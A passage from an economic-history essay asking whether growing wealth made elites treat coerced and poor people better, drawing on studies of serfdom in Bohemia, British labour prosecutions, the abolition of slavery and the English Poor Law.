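| After it, with towns and vacant farms within reach | 26 | 22 | 4 |
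| After it, with few towns and lords who return runaways | 26 | 14 | 12 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggested that western Europe resembled the middle row and eastern Europe the bottom row, because eastern towns were few and weak and western Europeans paid well for eastern grain. Montesquieu had likewise observed that foreign trade led Polish lords to oppress their peasants.

In the model, one employer's use of force also helps the others. A runaway may end up with another coercive lord, and the more likely that is, the less he gains by running. Coercion across a region therefore weakens workers' outside options, which would otherwise restrain each lord.

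The model also implies that a coerced worker is worse off under a more productive employer, because that employer gains more from his effort and so uses more force to get it. In a free labour market, by contrast, workers usually share in the profits of a productive firm. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also concluded that a coerced worker gains by learning a trade he could practise elsewhere, since it makes him harder to coerce, but loses by becoming better at his present work. He may even gain by damaging his master's equipment.

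These results depend on the assumption that employers do not have to compete to attract workers, which fits serfdom better than modern employment. The model also takes the law as given. It can show why a lord would want to coerce his peasants, but not why the Russian government helped him do it while the English government did so only weakly. Brenner's emphasis on political strength still matters for that question.

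### Forced labour in Bohemia

England and Russia differed in far more than the supply of labour, so comparisons between countries can't settle the argument. Klein and colleagues compared villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, where serfs made up over 99 percent of the rural population. A tax register of 1757 listed the land, households and forced labour of nearly 12,000 villages. For their main analysis, they matched 5,199 of these villages to a survey of 1654 to isolate differences in land per household that were already a century old.

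Villages with more land per household, where labour was scarcer, owed more forced labour. With 10 percent more land per household, villagers owed up to 4 percent more human labour. When Klein and colleagues also counted the work of draught animals, the increase was more than 5 percent in nearly 95 percent of villages. They suggest that lords could keep track of animals more easily than people. The effect shrank as land became more plentiful, perhaps because serfs with good farms of their own tried harder to avoid working for the lord.

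Differences in farm size may explain part of the result. A Bohemian household's labour dues depended on the size of its holding, and only full peasants had to bring animals. Villages with larger farms would therefore have owed more work even if their lords had ignored labour scarcity. The comparison also doesn't explain why Bohemia had serfdom in the first place, but it is evidence against the idea that scarcity protects workers who are forbidden to leave.

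Bohemian serfs had poor alternatives to working for their lords. Only 3 or 4 percent of the population lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, compared with 17 to 19 percent in western Europe. Townsmen used their privileges to keep serfs out of urban crafts. Villages close to larger towns outside their own estate tended to owe more forced labour, perhaps because those towns gave lords somewhere to sell their produce.

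The serfs' remaining way out was to run away to another lord, and the government closed it by requiring landlords to return each other's serfs. Each lord gained when others sent back his runaways but could profit by keeping theirs, so the requirement stopped lords from competing for labour as the Russian magnates had done. The government also sent soldiers when serfs rebelled in 1680. The emperor Joseph II abolished serfdom in 1781, but peasants still owed forced labour until 1848.

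### Prosecuting workers in industrial Britain

Even Britain, the richest economy of the mid-nineteenth century, sent workers to prison for leaving their jobs. Under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, a magistrate could sentence a worker who broke his contract to up to three months of hard labour, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. In the *Web Appendix* to their study of these laws, Naidu and Yuchtman trace them to the Statute of Labourers. The early rules applied most clearly to farm workers, and Parliament extended criminal penalties to new trades as industry grew.

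The main study, Naidu and Yuchtman's *Coercive contract enforcement* (2013), used official counts of prosecutions in the districts of England and Wales from 1858 to 1875, when magistrates heard roughly 10,000 such cases a year. It compared districts to see how prosecutions changed when employers needed workers more. A rise in the price of coal, for example, makes miners more valuable in coalfields but has little effect on labour in a district without mines. The study found that booms in textiles, iron and coal all increased prosecutions.

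In a boom, a miner under contract might hear of better pay at the next pit, and his employer would lose more if he left than in a slump, when few employers would bother to pursue a man they could hardly use. More workers may have been trying to leave during booms, so the rise in prosecutions doesn't necessarily mean that employers had become harsher. But employers used the criminal law most when labour was most valuable, which is also when workers would otherwise have gained most by moving.

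Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced all the regression tables, but the results held up in only half of their additional checks. The results changed when they compared these prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences, and when they allowed each region its own changes from year to year. The link between booms and prosecutions is therefore suggestive, though nobody disputes that employers used the law on a large scale.

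Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875. Wages then rose more in counties that had prosecuted more workers, and became more responsive to booms. Naidu and Yuchtman suggest a fairly benign explanation. Because the law stopped workers from leaving in good times, employers could promise steadier pay in bad ones, and some workers may have accepted lower wages in exchange for that security. Unlike serfs born on an estate, these workers had also agreed to their contracts. But a worker who later changed his mind could go to prison, and the historian Christopher Frank describes a sustained campaign against the penalties by trade unions, radical solicitors and the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote.

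Repeal came eight years after many urban working men gained the vote, which suggests that politicians had new reasons to listen to them, although the timing alone can't prove it. Growing wealth had not been enough to bring repeal, since Britain had been getting richer for decades while Parliament kept the penalties and magistrates enforced them.

Elites' need for labour protected workers only where they could leave, or had enough organisation or votes to win that right. Elsewhere, it gave elites a reason to hold on to them by force. Before 1875, coal owners' need for miners gave them a reason to prosecute men who left. Owners needed miners just as much afterwards, but once miners could leave without risking prison, owners had to offer better pay to keep them. English serfs had gained in a similar way when lords short of tenants took in other lords' runaways. Russian and Bohemian serfs were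 just as useful, but their governments sent runaways back.

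## Did rich societies end slavery out of conscience or under pressure?

Enslaved people in Britain's Caribbean colonies had less bargaining power than Bohemian serfs. They could not lawfully leave, had no vote, and lived thousands of miles from the Parliament that governed them. Yet Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted to end slavery in the colonies in 1833. If wealth can lead an elite to stop preying on people who can't force it to, abolition should be the best example.

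Steven Pinker places abolition within what he calls the humanitarian revolution, a series of reforms that gathered speed in the eighteenth century. Prussia, Austria and France, for example, stopped torturing suspects to obtain confessions. Pinker mainly credits the spread of books, which let readers imagine other people's lives, rather than rising incomes, because most of Europe's income growth came later. Abolition is a harder test of an elite's conscience than the end of torture, which cost governments little, because ending slavery meant giving up a large business.

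### Was slavery already failing?

If slavery had become unprofitable, its abolition would be weak evidence of conscience. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery had indeed stopped being profitable. In his account, the sugar islands began to decline after American independence. Their soil was exhausted, their planters were in debt, and they produced more sugar than their protected British market could absorb. This overproduction, he argued, led Parliament to end the slave trade and later slavery, while the abolitionists supplied the propaganda.

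Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) argued that British slavery was at the height of its potential. Using the same kind of trade statistics as Williams, Drescher found that the West Indies' share of British overseas trade was still rising in the early nineteenth century. Their long decline began well after Parliament banned the slave trade. British ships carried 52 percent of the Africans transported by traders between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar.

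In a 1988 review of the dispute in The New York Review of Books, the historian David Brion Davis judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis but had not explained why so many people at the time thought the islands were in decline. *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) offers a reason. Sugar prices and estimates of slave prices from Jamaican archives point to a glut that caused a financial crisis among planters just before 1807. This is compatible with Drescher's findings, since an industry can sell record amounts at prices that ruin many of its producers.

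The glut may also have weakened the planters' resistance. Britain had conquered new colonies with vast areas of uncultivated sugar land, and Leon-Ablan (2026), in *Geopolitics and institutional change*, argues that these wartime gains were central to winning Parliament's support for the 1807 ban. Planters on the old islands could have seen some advantage in denying workers to new competitors. They would have had no such reason to free the workers they already owned, so this motive helps explain the 1807 ban better than the 1833 act that abolished slavery.

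### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that suppressing the slave trade and freeing the slaves cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They added up government spending, lost trade and customs revenue, and the extra that consumers paid for sugar.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
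|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs duties no longer collected | 0.08% |
| Business lost in trading slaves and supplying the traders | 0.55% |
| Lower sales of goods to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower sales of goods to Britain's Caribbean colonies | 0.54% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Extra that Britons paid for sugar | 0.24% |
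| Published total | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95 percent. They match the published total only if the exports to West Africa are left out, perhaps because those exports overlap with the supplies to slave traders.

Naval, legal and diplomatic costs and compensation came to 0.14 percent of national income. Most of the total is business that Britons would supposedly have done if Parliament had left slavery alone. This lost business was probably substantial, since in the 35 years after 1807 sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. But how much Britain lost overall depends on how well its merchants and shipowners did in other trades. For comparison, rich countries' foreign aid, excluding aid that recipients had to spend in the donor country, averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

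About 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, mostly of disease. At the campaign's peak, more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but slave traders could often escape a search by flying another country's flag. Traders still brought about 2.25 million Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1860. The economic historian David Eltis estimated that they would have brought some 290,000 more without British pressure.

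Some supporters of abolition knew it would cost them money. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. But Britons' willingness to pay had limits. Protecting sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers more than £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, when Parliament ended the protection and let in slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil on equal terms. Planters there then bought more slaves, and by the late 1840s West Africa was exporting over 78,000 people a year, close to the record of the 1780s. British mills also continued to spin cotton picked by American slaves.

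### Why did people who owned no slaves object?

Many Europeans were horrified by the slave trade long before they acted against it, as a historian of abolition points out in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*. In two 1985 essays, the historian Thomas Haskell tried to explain why horror eventually led to action. Flynn (2017) sets out Haskell's argument in *Philosophers, Historians, and Suffering Strangers*.

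Haskell imagined a scholar who knows that someone in Bombay will starve next week. The scholar could sell his car, fly there and save that person, but he stays at home without feeling like a killer, because hardly anyone makes such a journey. If he could save the stranger by pressing a button, he would be a monster not to press it. Haskell concluded that people feel responsible for distant suffering only when they believe they ought to help strangers, see their own inaction as one of its causes, and have a fairly ordinary way of relieving it.

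He thought the market supplied much of what had been missing. Long-distance trade taught people to trace how their actions affected distant strangers, while mass petitions and boycotts gave them a way to act against slavery. Commerce could therefore inspire a campaign against slavery without making merchants any gentler.

Davis had offered a less flattering explanation. *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism* (Sinha, 2019) recounts his argument that the attack on slavery indirectly made wage labour look legitimate. On this view, Quaker employers could condemn the plantation more easily than the factory because they profited from the factory. Haskell replied that everyone's conscience is selective, since nobody tries to relieve all the suffering they could. But that doesn't explain why people so often overlook the suffering they profit from.

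Critics also object that Haskell treated distant observers as people who merely failed to help, when a Londoner who bought Jamaican sugar was already paying for the plantation. The Dutch are also a problem for his argument, because they were among the most commercial people in Europe but produced no comparable mass movement against slavery and kept it in their colonies until 1863.

Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, tested whether opposition to slavery was linked to industry by collecting about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Parishes sent more petitions as they industrialised. Manufacturers were the largest group of signatories on a Manchester petition of 1806, and they tended to sign before merchants and lawyers. Manufacturers in Parliament were also more likely than other members to vote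 with the anti-slavery side in 1833.

Only one manufacturer in that Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30 percent of the members with merchant interests. Members who owned slaves were significantly more likely to oppose abolition. Manufacturers, unlike merchants, were more likely to speak of harm and fairness, even when debating other subjects. If long-distance trade had widened people's sense of responsibility, merchants should have shown it most.

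Industrial growth therefore seems to have helped abolition by enriching people who did not live off slaves, much more than by changing those who did. But financial ties to slavery do not fully explain who supported abolition. Members with noble titles were no keener on it than anyone else, though only 7 percent of them had links to slave ownership.

Religion also moved many campaigners. The core of the movement came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the Dissenters wanted above all to reform England, and saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church. Many also feared that God would punish the nation for its sins. Those who opposed slavery for that reason were partly responding to a threat, though not one from the slaves.

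### Revolts, petitions and votes

Enslaved people had some leverage. In 1791 they rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and their armies went on to defeat French, British and Spanish forces. French commissioners proclaimed emancipation there in 1793 to win the rebels' support against foreign invaders, and the revolutionary government in Paris extended it to the other colonies the next year. In 1802 Napoleon reversed the policy and sent armies to the Caribbean. They won in Guadeloupe and restored slavery there, but they lost in Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. The same government ruled both colonies, so France's wealth and ideas can't explain why slavery returned to only one of them.

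Fear of revolution made British conservatives suspicious of reform and delayed abolition for more than a decade. But after Napoleon restored slavery, abolitionists could present their cause as proof of Britain's moral superiority over France.

A revolt in Jamaica had a more direct influence. *Jamaican Christian Missions and the Great Slave Rebellion of 1831–2* (Short, 2011) describes how enslaved people there planned to stop work on 25 December 1831. The strike became an uprising of perhaps 60,000 people, a fifth of the island's slaves, and damaged about a tenth of the sugar estates. Officially, 207 people were killed and 312 executed, but the true number of deaths may have been closer to a thousand. Planters' militias also burned Baptist and Methodist churches, which enraged Dissenters in Britain.

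Leon-Ablan (2024) argues in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* that revolts turned some slave owners in favour of abolition. A revolt destroyed property, raised the cost of security and lowered the price of slaves, so owners in Britain became more willing to give them up for compensation. Among 192 English and Welsh boroughs, those with more residents who owned slaves in rebellious colonies were more likely to have an MP who voted with the abolitionists in 1833. Leon-Ablan estimates that revolts added 37 to 43 votes for abolition.

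The evidence for this motive is weaker than the total suggests. As a check, Leon-Ablan tested owners in colonies without large revolts and found no statistically significant effect. But the estimate for St Vincent, one of those colonies, was larger than the one for Jamaica, just less precise. The votes also concerned compensation and apprenticeship, a period of forced labour that was to follow slavery. Abolitionists wanted to pay owners less and treat the apprentices better, so an owner hoping for a good price had little reason to want his MP to side with them.

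Abolitionists also put pressure on Parliament from within Britain. Kaufmann and Pape give the size of their main petition campaigns.

| Year | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 102 | more than 60,000 |
| 1791–92 | 519 | about 390,000 |
| 1833 | 5,020 | nearly 1.5 million |

In 1833, petitions for emancipation carried almost twice as many signatures as Britain had voters. One petition, nearly half a mile long, had the names of 187,000 women. Very few of the signatories can have expected to gain anything from emancipation, so the petitions are the best evidence that large numbers of people cared about strangers who could do nothing for them.

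But Parliament did not always do what petitioners asked. It ignored a mass campaign against allowing Catholics into Parliament, and it banned the slave trade only in 1807, fifteen years after the second wave of anti-slavery petitions. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the ban partly to conservatives who wanted to look responsive to the public without sharing power. The planters and merchants who depended on slavery had only 20 to 36 reliable supporters in the House of Commons, and most of the landowners there had little to lose from a ban.

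The Reform Act of 1832, which followed riots and mass meetings, gave the campaigners more power. Dissenters now made up about 21 percent of voters. In that year's election, 140 to 200 candidates who had promised to support emancipation won seats, and Parliament passed the abolition act the following summer. So emancipation owed much to sympathy, but its supporters needed votes to make it law.

### Paying the owners

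Parliament gave the slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 5 percent of Britain's yearly output, and gave the slaves nothing. Most abolitionist leaders opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could own a person, but Parliament's upper-class majority wanted to protect the principle of private property. Owners had found their slaves increasingly hard to sell, so Leon-Ablan describes the payment as effectively a bailout.

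The act took effect on 1 August 1834, but instead of freeing the slaves it made them apprentices, who had to keep working for their former owners, mostly without pay. The government had first proposed twelve years of apprenticeship, but Parliament required it to end by 1840. Owners treated apprentices no better than before. After two more rounds of petitions, apprenticeship ended in August 1838.

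Few freed people would then accept plantation discipline, and those who could get land had an alternative, as Domar's argument about free land would predict. Planters turned to indentured workers, who signed fixed-term contracts and could go to prison for breaking them. Hundreds of thousands came from India to Trinidad and British Guiana. Indenture was less predatory than slavery because recruits had agreed to go, although some had been deceived about the work. But it still met the planters' need for workers who could not leave.

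### The United States

American slaveholders were among the richest people in the country, but their wealth did not make them want slavery any less. By 1860 the South held nearly four million enslaved people, whose market value exceeded that of all the country's railways and factories. The price of a young male field hand in New Orleans had more than doubled since the mid-1840s. Slavery was growing without new captives from Africa because births among enslaved Americans outnumbered deaths, unlike in Brazil and most of the Caribbean.

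Northern states had abolished slavery after the Revolution, but their economies had depended on it much less than the South's did. In the South, slaveholders controlled the state governments, so Northern voters who disliked slavery had no lawful way to end it there. In 1860 those voters elected Abraham Lincoln, who promised only to stop slavery from spreading. Eleven Southern states tried to leave the Union, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. Enslaved people weakened the South by fleeing to the Union army, in which about 180,000 Black men served.

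British owners accepted abolition once Parliament was ready to impose it and pay for it. In the United States, even the slave states that stayed in the Union rejected a similar bargain in 1862, when Lincoln offered them federal money to free their slaves gradually. Delaware and Kentucky later voted against the Thirteenth Amendment, and slavery remained legal in both states until the amendment ended it in December 1865.

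## Why did England treat its poor more harshly as it grew richer?

In 1834, a year after voting to free Britain's slaves, Parliament voted to make relief harder for the English poor to get. Over the next half-century England became much richer, yet it spent far less per person on poor relief than it had in the 1820s. Most people on relief were old, sick, widowed or orphaned. They had little to bargain with, so their treatment is a good test of whether wealth alone makes elites kinder.

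### Relief before 1834

In acts of 1598 and 1601, known as the Old Poor Law, Parliament made each parish support its own poor from a local property tax, the poor rate. The purchasing power of wages had fallen by about 60 percent in a century, and Henry VIII had closed the monasteries that gave alms. The economic historian George Boyer thinks Parliament wanted to prevent starvation and keep order. From 1723 parishes could refuse relief to anyone who would not enter a workhouse, but most went on giving outdoor relief (money or goods for people living at home).

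Working men began to receive relief in large numbers in the late eighteenth century. In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, magistrates in Berkshire met at Speenhamland and set a minimum weekly income for labouring families. When a large loaf cost one shilling (12 pence), a man was to have 3 shillings for himself and 1 shilling and 6 pence each for his wife and children. For every penny the loaf rose above a shilling, the minimum rose by 3 pence for the man and a penny for each dependant. If the family earned less than the total, the parish paid the difference. The table shows the result for a family that earned 8 shillings a week.

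| Price of the loaf | Family | Minimum income | Parish pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | Couple with two children | 7s 6d | Nothing |
| 1s 4d | Couple with two children | 9s 6d | 1s 6d |
| 1s 4d | Couple with four children | 13s 2d | 5s 2d |

Magistrates across southern England used similar scales, but usually dropped them when food became cheaper. Allowances for large families and winter payments to unemployed farm workers lasted longer. In the 1820s England spent two and a half times as much per head on relief as the Netherlands and five times as much as Belgium, according to Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*

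Boyer's figures show how spending on poor relief rose and fell. They include the economic historian Peter Lindert's estimates of relief as a share of GDP. Dividing relief per head by that share gives a rough estimate of income per head.

| Year | Relief as share of GDP | Real relief per head (1803 = 100) | Approximate real income per head (1748–50 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1748–50 | 1.0% | 46 | 100 |
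| 1803 | 2.2% | 100 | 101 |
| 1821 | 2.7% | 114 | 92 |
| 1831 | 2.0% | 108 | 117 |
| 1841 | 1.1% | 62 | 119 |
| 1861 | 0.9% | 60 | 151 |
| 1881 | 0.7% | 69 | 213 |

Relief peaked at 2.7 percent of GDP in 1818–20, then fell by 43 percent per head in real terms between 1831 and 1841. The income column is reliable only for the broad direction, because errors in either of the other columns affect it. But relief more than doubled while income per head barely changed, then fell as income grew, which is close to the opposite of what the wealth explanation predicts.

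Some of the earlier rise reflected greater need rather than greater generosity. In the grain-growing south, the purchasing power of farm wages fell by 19 percent between the late 1760s and 1795, and women and children were losing work in spinning. In the north and midlands, where industry competed for workers, farm wages were about 50 percent higher in the 1820s than in 1770, and fewer people needed relief.

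### The workhouse test

The government appointed a commission on the poor laws in 1832, after a revolt by farm workers. Its report, by the economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick, proposed a rule called "less eligibility", under which a pauper should always live worse than the lowest-paid independent labourer. Senior and Chadwick wanted able-bodied people and their families to receive relief only inside a workhouse. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions, each under a board of guardians, and created a national commission to supervise them.

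Senior and Chadwick did not want to let people starve. They wrote that refusing relief to someone in danger of perishing was "repugnant to the common sentiments of mankind", and the reform kept the legal right to relief. Guardians were to offer the poor a clean but monotonous and confining life, and they expected most to decline it.

Refusing someone a pension is neglect, but the workhouse test comes closer to predation, because guardians used people's hunger to make them give up their freedom. Inmates agreed to enter only because they had no better way to eat.

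The workhouse test saved money only on the people who refused to enter. In 1842 each inmate cost 63 percent more than a person on outdoor relief, so a union that stopped paying 100 people at home and offered them the workhouse instead saved money only if fewer than about 61 went in.

Many guardians softened the rules. Some northern industrial towns resisted the new system for years, and the national commission allowed unions without workhouses to relieve men at home if the men did set tasks. Other unions may have recorded unemployed men as ill, since illness remained a lawful reason for relief at home. The historian Lynn Hollen Lees found that, in nine towns and London parishes around 1850, most working-age men who got help received it at home. Other historians argue from the national figures that guardians had largely stopped giving such men relief at home by then. Between 1841 and 1871,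 only 12 to 15 percent of paupers were in workhouses.

Clark and Page (2008), in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, compared 2,803 parishes and townships before and after the reform and found that the cuts fell almost entirely on places that had paid the most. Annual relief per resident fell from £0.42 to £0.40 in places that had paid less than £0.60, and from £1.07 to £0.68 elsewhere. They think the low-paying parishes had mainly supported old people and orphans, whom the new rules hardly affected, while the others had also been topping up wages.

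Old people and widows lost more in the 1870s, when guardians across England and Wales cut outdoor relief for every kind of pauper. No new law required this, but officials at the Local Government Board, which now supervised the guardians, encouraged it, as did the Charity Organisation Society, a private body founded in 1869. They argued that outdoor relief destroyed self-reliance and that the workhouse would lower taxes by discouraging applicants. The number of people on outdoor relief fell by 33 percent between 1871 and 1876. But in 1893 most paupers in Leeds, Bradford and Newcastle still received relief at home, while most in Liverpool, Manchester and Birmingham were in workhouses. By 1911, 35 percent of all paupers were in workhouses.

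During the same campaign, in 1875, Parliament ended prison sentences for workers who left their jobs, so men with unions and votes gained freedom while paupers lost support. Many better-paid workers also had less reason to defend the Poor Law because they had joined friendly societies, mutual-aid clubs that paid members when they fell ill. Few members ever had to ask the parish for help.

### Who wanted the cuts?

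The economist Thomas Malthus made the best-known argument for cutting relief. He reasoned that an allowance for each child removed a poor couple's main reason to delay marriage. More children would later mean more workers, lower wages and more people in need, so he argued that the poor laws "create the poor which they maintain". He proposed denying relief to everyone born after a certain date. David Ricardo, another leading economist, also wanted to abolish the system gradually, according to an essay by Boyer for the economics website Econlib.

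The 1834 commissioners worried more that relief discouraged work. At Stradbroke in Suffolk, a man with three children was entitled to 12 shillings and 3 pence a week when farm workers earned 8 shillings. If he earned another shilling, the parish could pay him a shilling less, so he gained nothing by working harder. In 81 of 261 rural parishes surveyed in 1832–33, the minimum income for a family with three young children was at least as high as the ordinary farm wage.

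These ideas shaped the reform, but they can't explain its timing. Malthus published his argument in 1798, but relief kept rising for another two decades. Parishes had also been free since 1782 to form unions much like those of 1834. Clark and Page (2000) note in *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?* that these unions covered only 10 percent of the population when Parliament made them general.

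Boyer thinks poor relief rose partly because farmers had found a way to make their neighbours pay part of their workers' income. Grain farms needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. Suppose a labourer will move to a town unless his family gets £22 a year, but a farmer needs him for only 32 weeks, at a cost of £16. If the farmer lays him off for the winter, the parish provides the other £6. Where farmers pay two-thirds of the poor rate, they contribute £4 of that, and shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers pay the remaining £2. The farmers keep their harvest worker for £2 less than if they had paid the full £22 themselves. They could arrange this because large property holders had up to six votes each in parish elections.

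In Boyer's account, labourers received relief because farmers needed them and the labourers could leave. Part of that relief was in effect wages, so the fall in relief after 1834 exaggerates how much less the rich were willing to give. Boyer also argues that the 1834 act weakened the farmers who had gained from the old arrangement.

Clark and Page object that farmers' interests can't explain why towns followed the same regional pattern. In 1829–33 the most urban parishes spent £0.78 per resident on relief in the south-east and £0.25 in the north, although few people in either group worked on farms. Attitudes to relief may have differed between regions. Boyer's explanation probably accounts for some of the spending in grain districts, but not for the whole national rise.

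Fear of disorder was another reason to pay for poor relief. The judge Matthew Hale, in a book published in 1683 after his death, warned that the rich could not safely stay rich among many very poor people. Greif and Iyigun compared 39 English counties to test whether relief prevented unrest. They measured how much each county raised for relief and other local spending at six dates between 1685 and 1815, and counted food riots in the years after each date. A county that raised one standard deviation more per head had about half as many food riots.

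The result was no longer statistically significant across the full set of dates when Greif and Iyigun allowed for changes common to all counties in each period. After 1815, counties with more relief had more riots. The effect returned when they excluded those years or used a second list of riots. But they found more protests over land and enclosure where relief was higher, so relief did not calm people in general.

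If poor relief did prevent unrest before about 1800, taxpayers later had less reason to keep paying for it. Farm workers revolted in 1830 in the south, where relief was high, and ministers could have concluded that generosity no longer kept the peace. They responded to the revolt by making relief harsher.

Before 1834, labourers could also put pressure on the overseers who ran parish relief by appealing to a magistrate, who was usually a large landowner. An appeal might force an overseer to travel miles to defend his decision, so overseers often gave way at the mere threat of one. Dunkley's *Paternalism, the Magistracy and Poor Relief in England, 1795-1834* reports, from a survey of 1832, that magistrates directed relief in 488 of the 784 parishes that gave a usable answer and sometimes intervened in another 61. When the commissioners asked what would happen if parish ratepayers had the final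 say, 272 of 291 clear answers predicted less spending.

When the 1834 Poor Law Amendment Act passed, many overseers believed that magistrates could no longer overrule them, and they cut relief so sharply that even the new national commissioners were horrified. In Bedfordshire, sixty paupers from one parish appealed on a single day. The county's landowners asked London for help, and the official sent there reported that the landowners mainly wanted to know how to prevent "a congregation of unemployed Labourers".

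Magistrates were richer than the farmers and shopkeepers they overruled, and Dunkley thinks their wealth made them less anxious about the poor rate. He also found that many sincerely believed they had a duty to protect the poor. This is some evidence that wealth makes people more generous. But magistrates had good reason to fear riots, and they were often ordering other people to pay, since the rate fell on the occupiers of property rather than its owners.

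Landowners appear to have been less generous when they had more control over spending on poor relief. In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, Chapman (2020) describes how they came to dominate the new boards of guardians. A large owner who farmed his own land could have twelve votes, and magistrates sat on the boards without being elected. Anyone who had received relief in the past year had no vote. Senior and Chadwick had also told landowners that heavy relief was reducing their rents, by half or more in some parishes. By 1861, relief per head in the rural unions Chapman studied had fallen by 30 percent.

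### Did the cuts bring the promised gains?

If generous relief had made labourers idle and discouraged landowners from improving their fields, the parishes that cut relief most should have prospered most. Clark and Page tested this with farm rents. If relief had simply transferred money from landowners to the poor, each £1 cut should have raised rents by £1. If it had also made farming less productive, rents should have risen by more than £1. If it had been part of labourers' wages, farmers would have had to raise wages to replace it, and rents should have risen by less than £1.

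Across 2,207 rural parishes, Clark and Page estimated that a £1 cut in poor relief raised rents by about £0.25 after adjusting for differences between parishes, with a margin of error from a fall of £0.40 to a rise of £0.90. Without those adjustments, the rise was about £1. The exact gain to landowners is therefore uncertain, but neither estimate supports the claim that relief did large hidden damage. The commissioners had expected surplus workers to leave the countryside, but the cuts had no clear effect on where people lived. *Welfare reform, 1834* (2019), the published version of the study, also found no evidence of the costs that the political economists had alleged. Malthus may have had a stronger case on population, since Boyer found higher birth rates where parishes paid child allowances, but other historians dispute this.

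The cuts did measurable harm. *The New Poor Law and the health of the population of England* (Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues, 2023) found that a 10 percent cut in relief was associated with a rise of 1.5 to 2 percent in deaths among young children. It estimates that the cuts after 1834 raised this mortality by 8 to 10 percent and lowered rural life expectancy at birth by 2 to 4 percent. Families could suffer while rents rose little, because farmers who replaced relief with wages had no reason to pay a man more when he had more children. Research summarised in the University of Warwick's *The impact of welfare reforms* also links the cuts to crime, mainly in winter, when farms had little work.

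An optimist can reply that the poor needed less relief because real wages were rising. A labourer with a better wage and a friendly society to pay him when he was ill was surely better off than one who depended on the parish. Lower spending on relief could then be a sign of success rather than declining generosity.

This describes what happened to many workers well, but it does not explain why relief fell by 43 percent in a single decade, or why young children became more likely to die in places with larger cuts. It also applies poorly to the people who most often needed relief, since only about 5 percent of paupers in the later nineteenth century were able-bodied men. Higher wages could help an orphan or a sick widow only if a relative earned and shared them.

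Fewer people on relief did not necessarily mean less poverty. In York, 3,451 people received relief at some point in 1900, but Seebohm Rowntree, who surveyed the city's poor, estimated that 7,230 could not afford basic necessities. By then many of the poor thought relief so shameful that they would do almost anything to avoid it.

Growing wealth probably did improve the help that remained. Spending per pauper more than doubled in real terms between 1851 and 1891, partly because workhouses were costly and partly because guardians paid for more medical care. At the same time, England tried much harder to keep people from applying.

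### Democratic boards and the Liberal reforms

In 1894, ten years after farm workers gained the parliamentary vote, Parliament passed an act that ended the landowners' advantages on the boards of guardians. It gave each voter one vote, introduced the secret ballot, and removed magistrates' automatic seats and the property requirement for candidates. The act reorganised local government as a whole, and reforming poor relief was not its main purpose.

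Chapman compared 225 rural unions from 1885 to 1905. If landowners had been holding relief down, spending should have risen most after the 1894 reform in the unions where they had been strongest. He estimated inequality from the share of each union's servants who worked for the top 5 percent of households in the 1881 census. Spending rose in all kinds of unions after the reform, but the rise per head was larger in the most unequal third than in the most equal third, by 6 to 9 percent of the typical level before the reform. The difference was smaller and less certain when he measured inequality by where the gentry lived.

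The old board of the Stow union had sent applicants to the workhouse if it had the least doubt about them. Farm workers then won a majority, and within a few weeks outdoor relief rose from £45 to £92 a week. The new guardians at Brixworth in Northamptonshire, a union famous for refusing outdoor relief, brought it back and improved the workhouse.

Voters supported relief partly out of self-interest. About 30 percent of people over 60 received it in a given year, so many voters could expect to need it themselves or had parents who did. Magistrates could also order people to support their destitute relatives, which gave even comfortable families a reason to prefer public relief.

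Farmers still held most of the seats after 1894, because few labourers could spare the time to serve. The labourers' movement at Stow had relied on money from a farm workers' union, and it faded when the money ran out. But farmers do not seem to have revived the old winter subsidy. The number of people on outdoor relief did not become more seasonal, and much of the later increase in spending went on conditions inside workhouses.

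Between 1906 and 1911, a Liberal government began to help the poor outside the Poor Law. Parliament allowed free meals for needy schoolchildren in 1906, introduced school medical inspections in 1907, and gave pensions to poor people over 70 in 1908. In 1911 it set up national insurance against sickness and unemployment. Old people who qualified for a pension no longer had to ask the Poor Law guardians for relief. The Poor Law itself survived until Parliament built the welfare state after 1945.

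England was both richer and more democratic in 1906 than in 1834, so either growing wealth or the poor's greater political leverage could explain the Liberal reforms. The 1894 reform is better evidence for leverage. It made all Poor Law unions democratic at once, but landowners had more power to lose in some unions than in others, so Chapman could compare them. He also found little sign that unions spent more on relief as their property became more valuable.

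## How did the richest industrial states treat the people they colonised?

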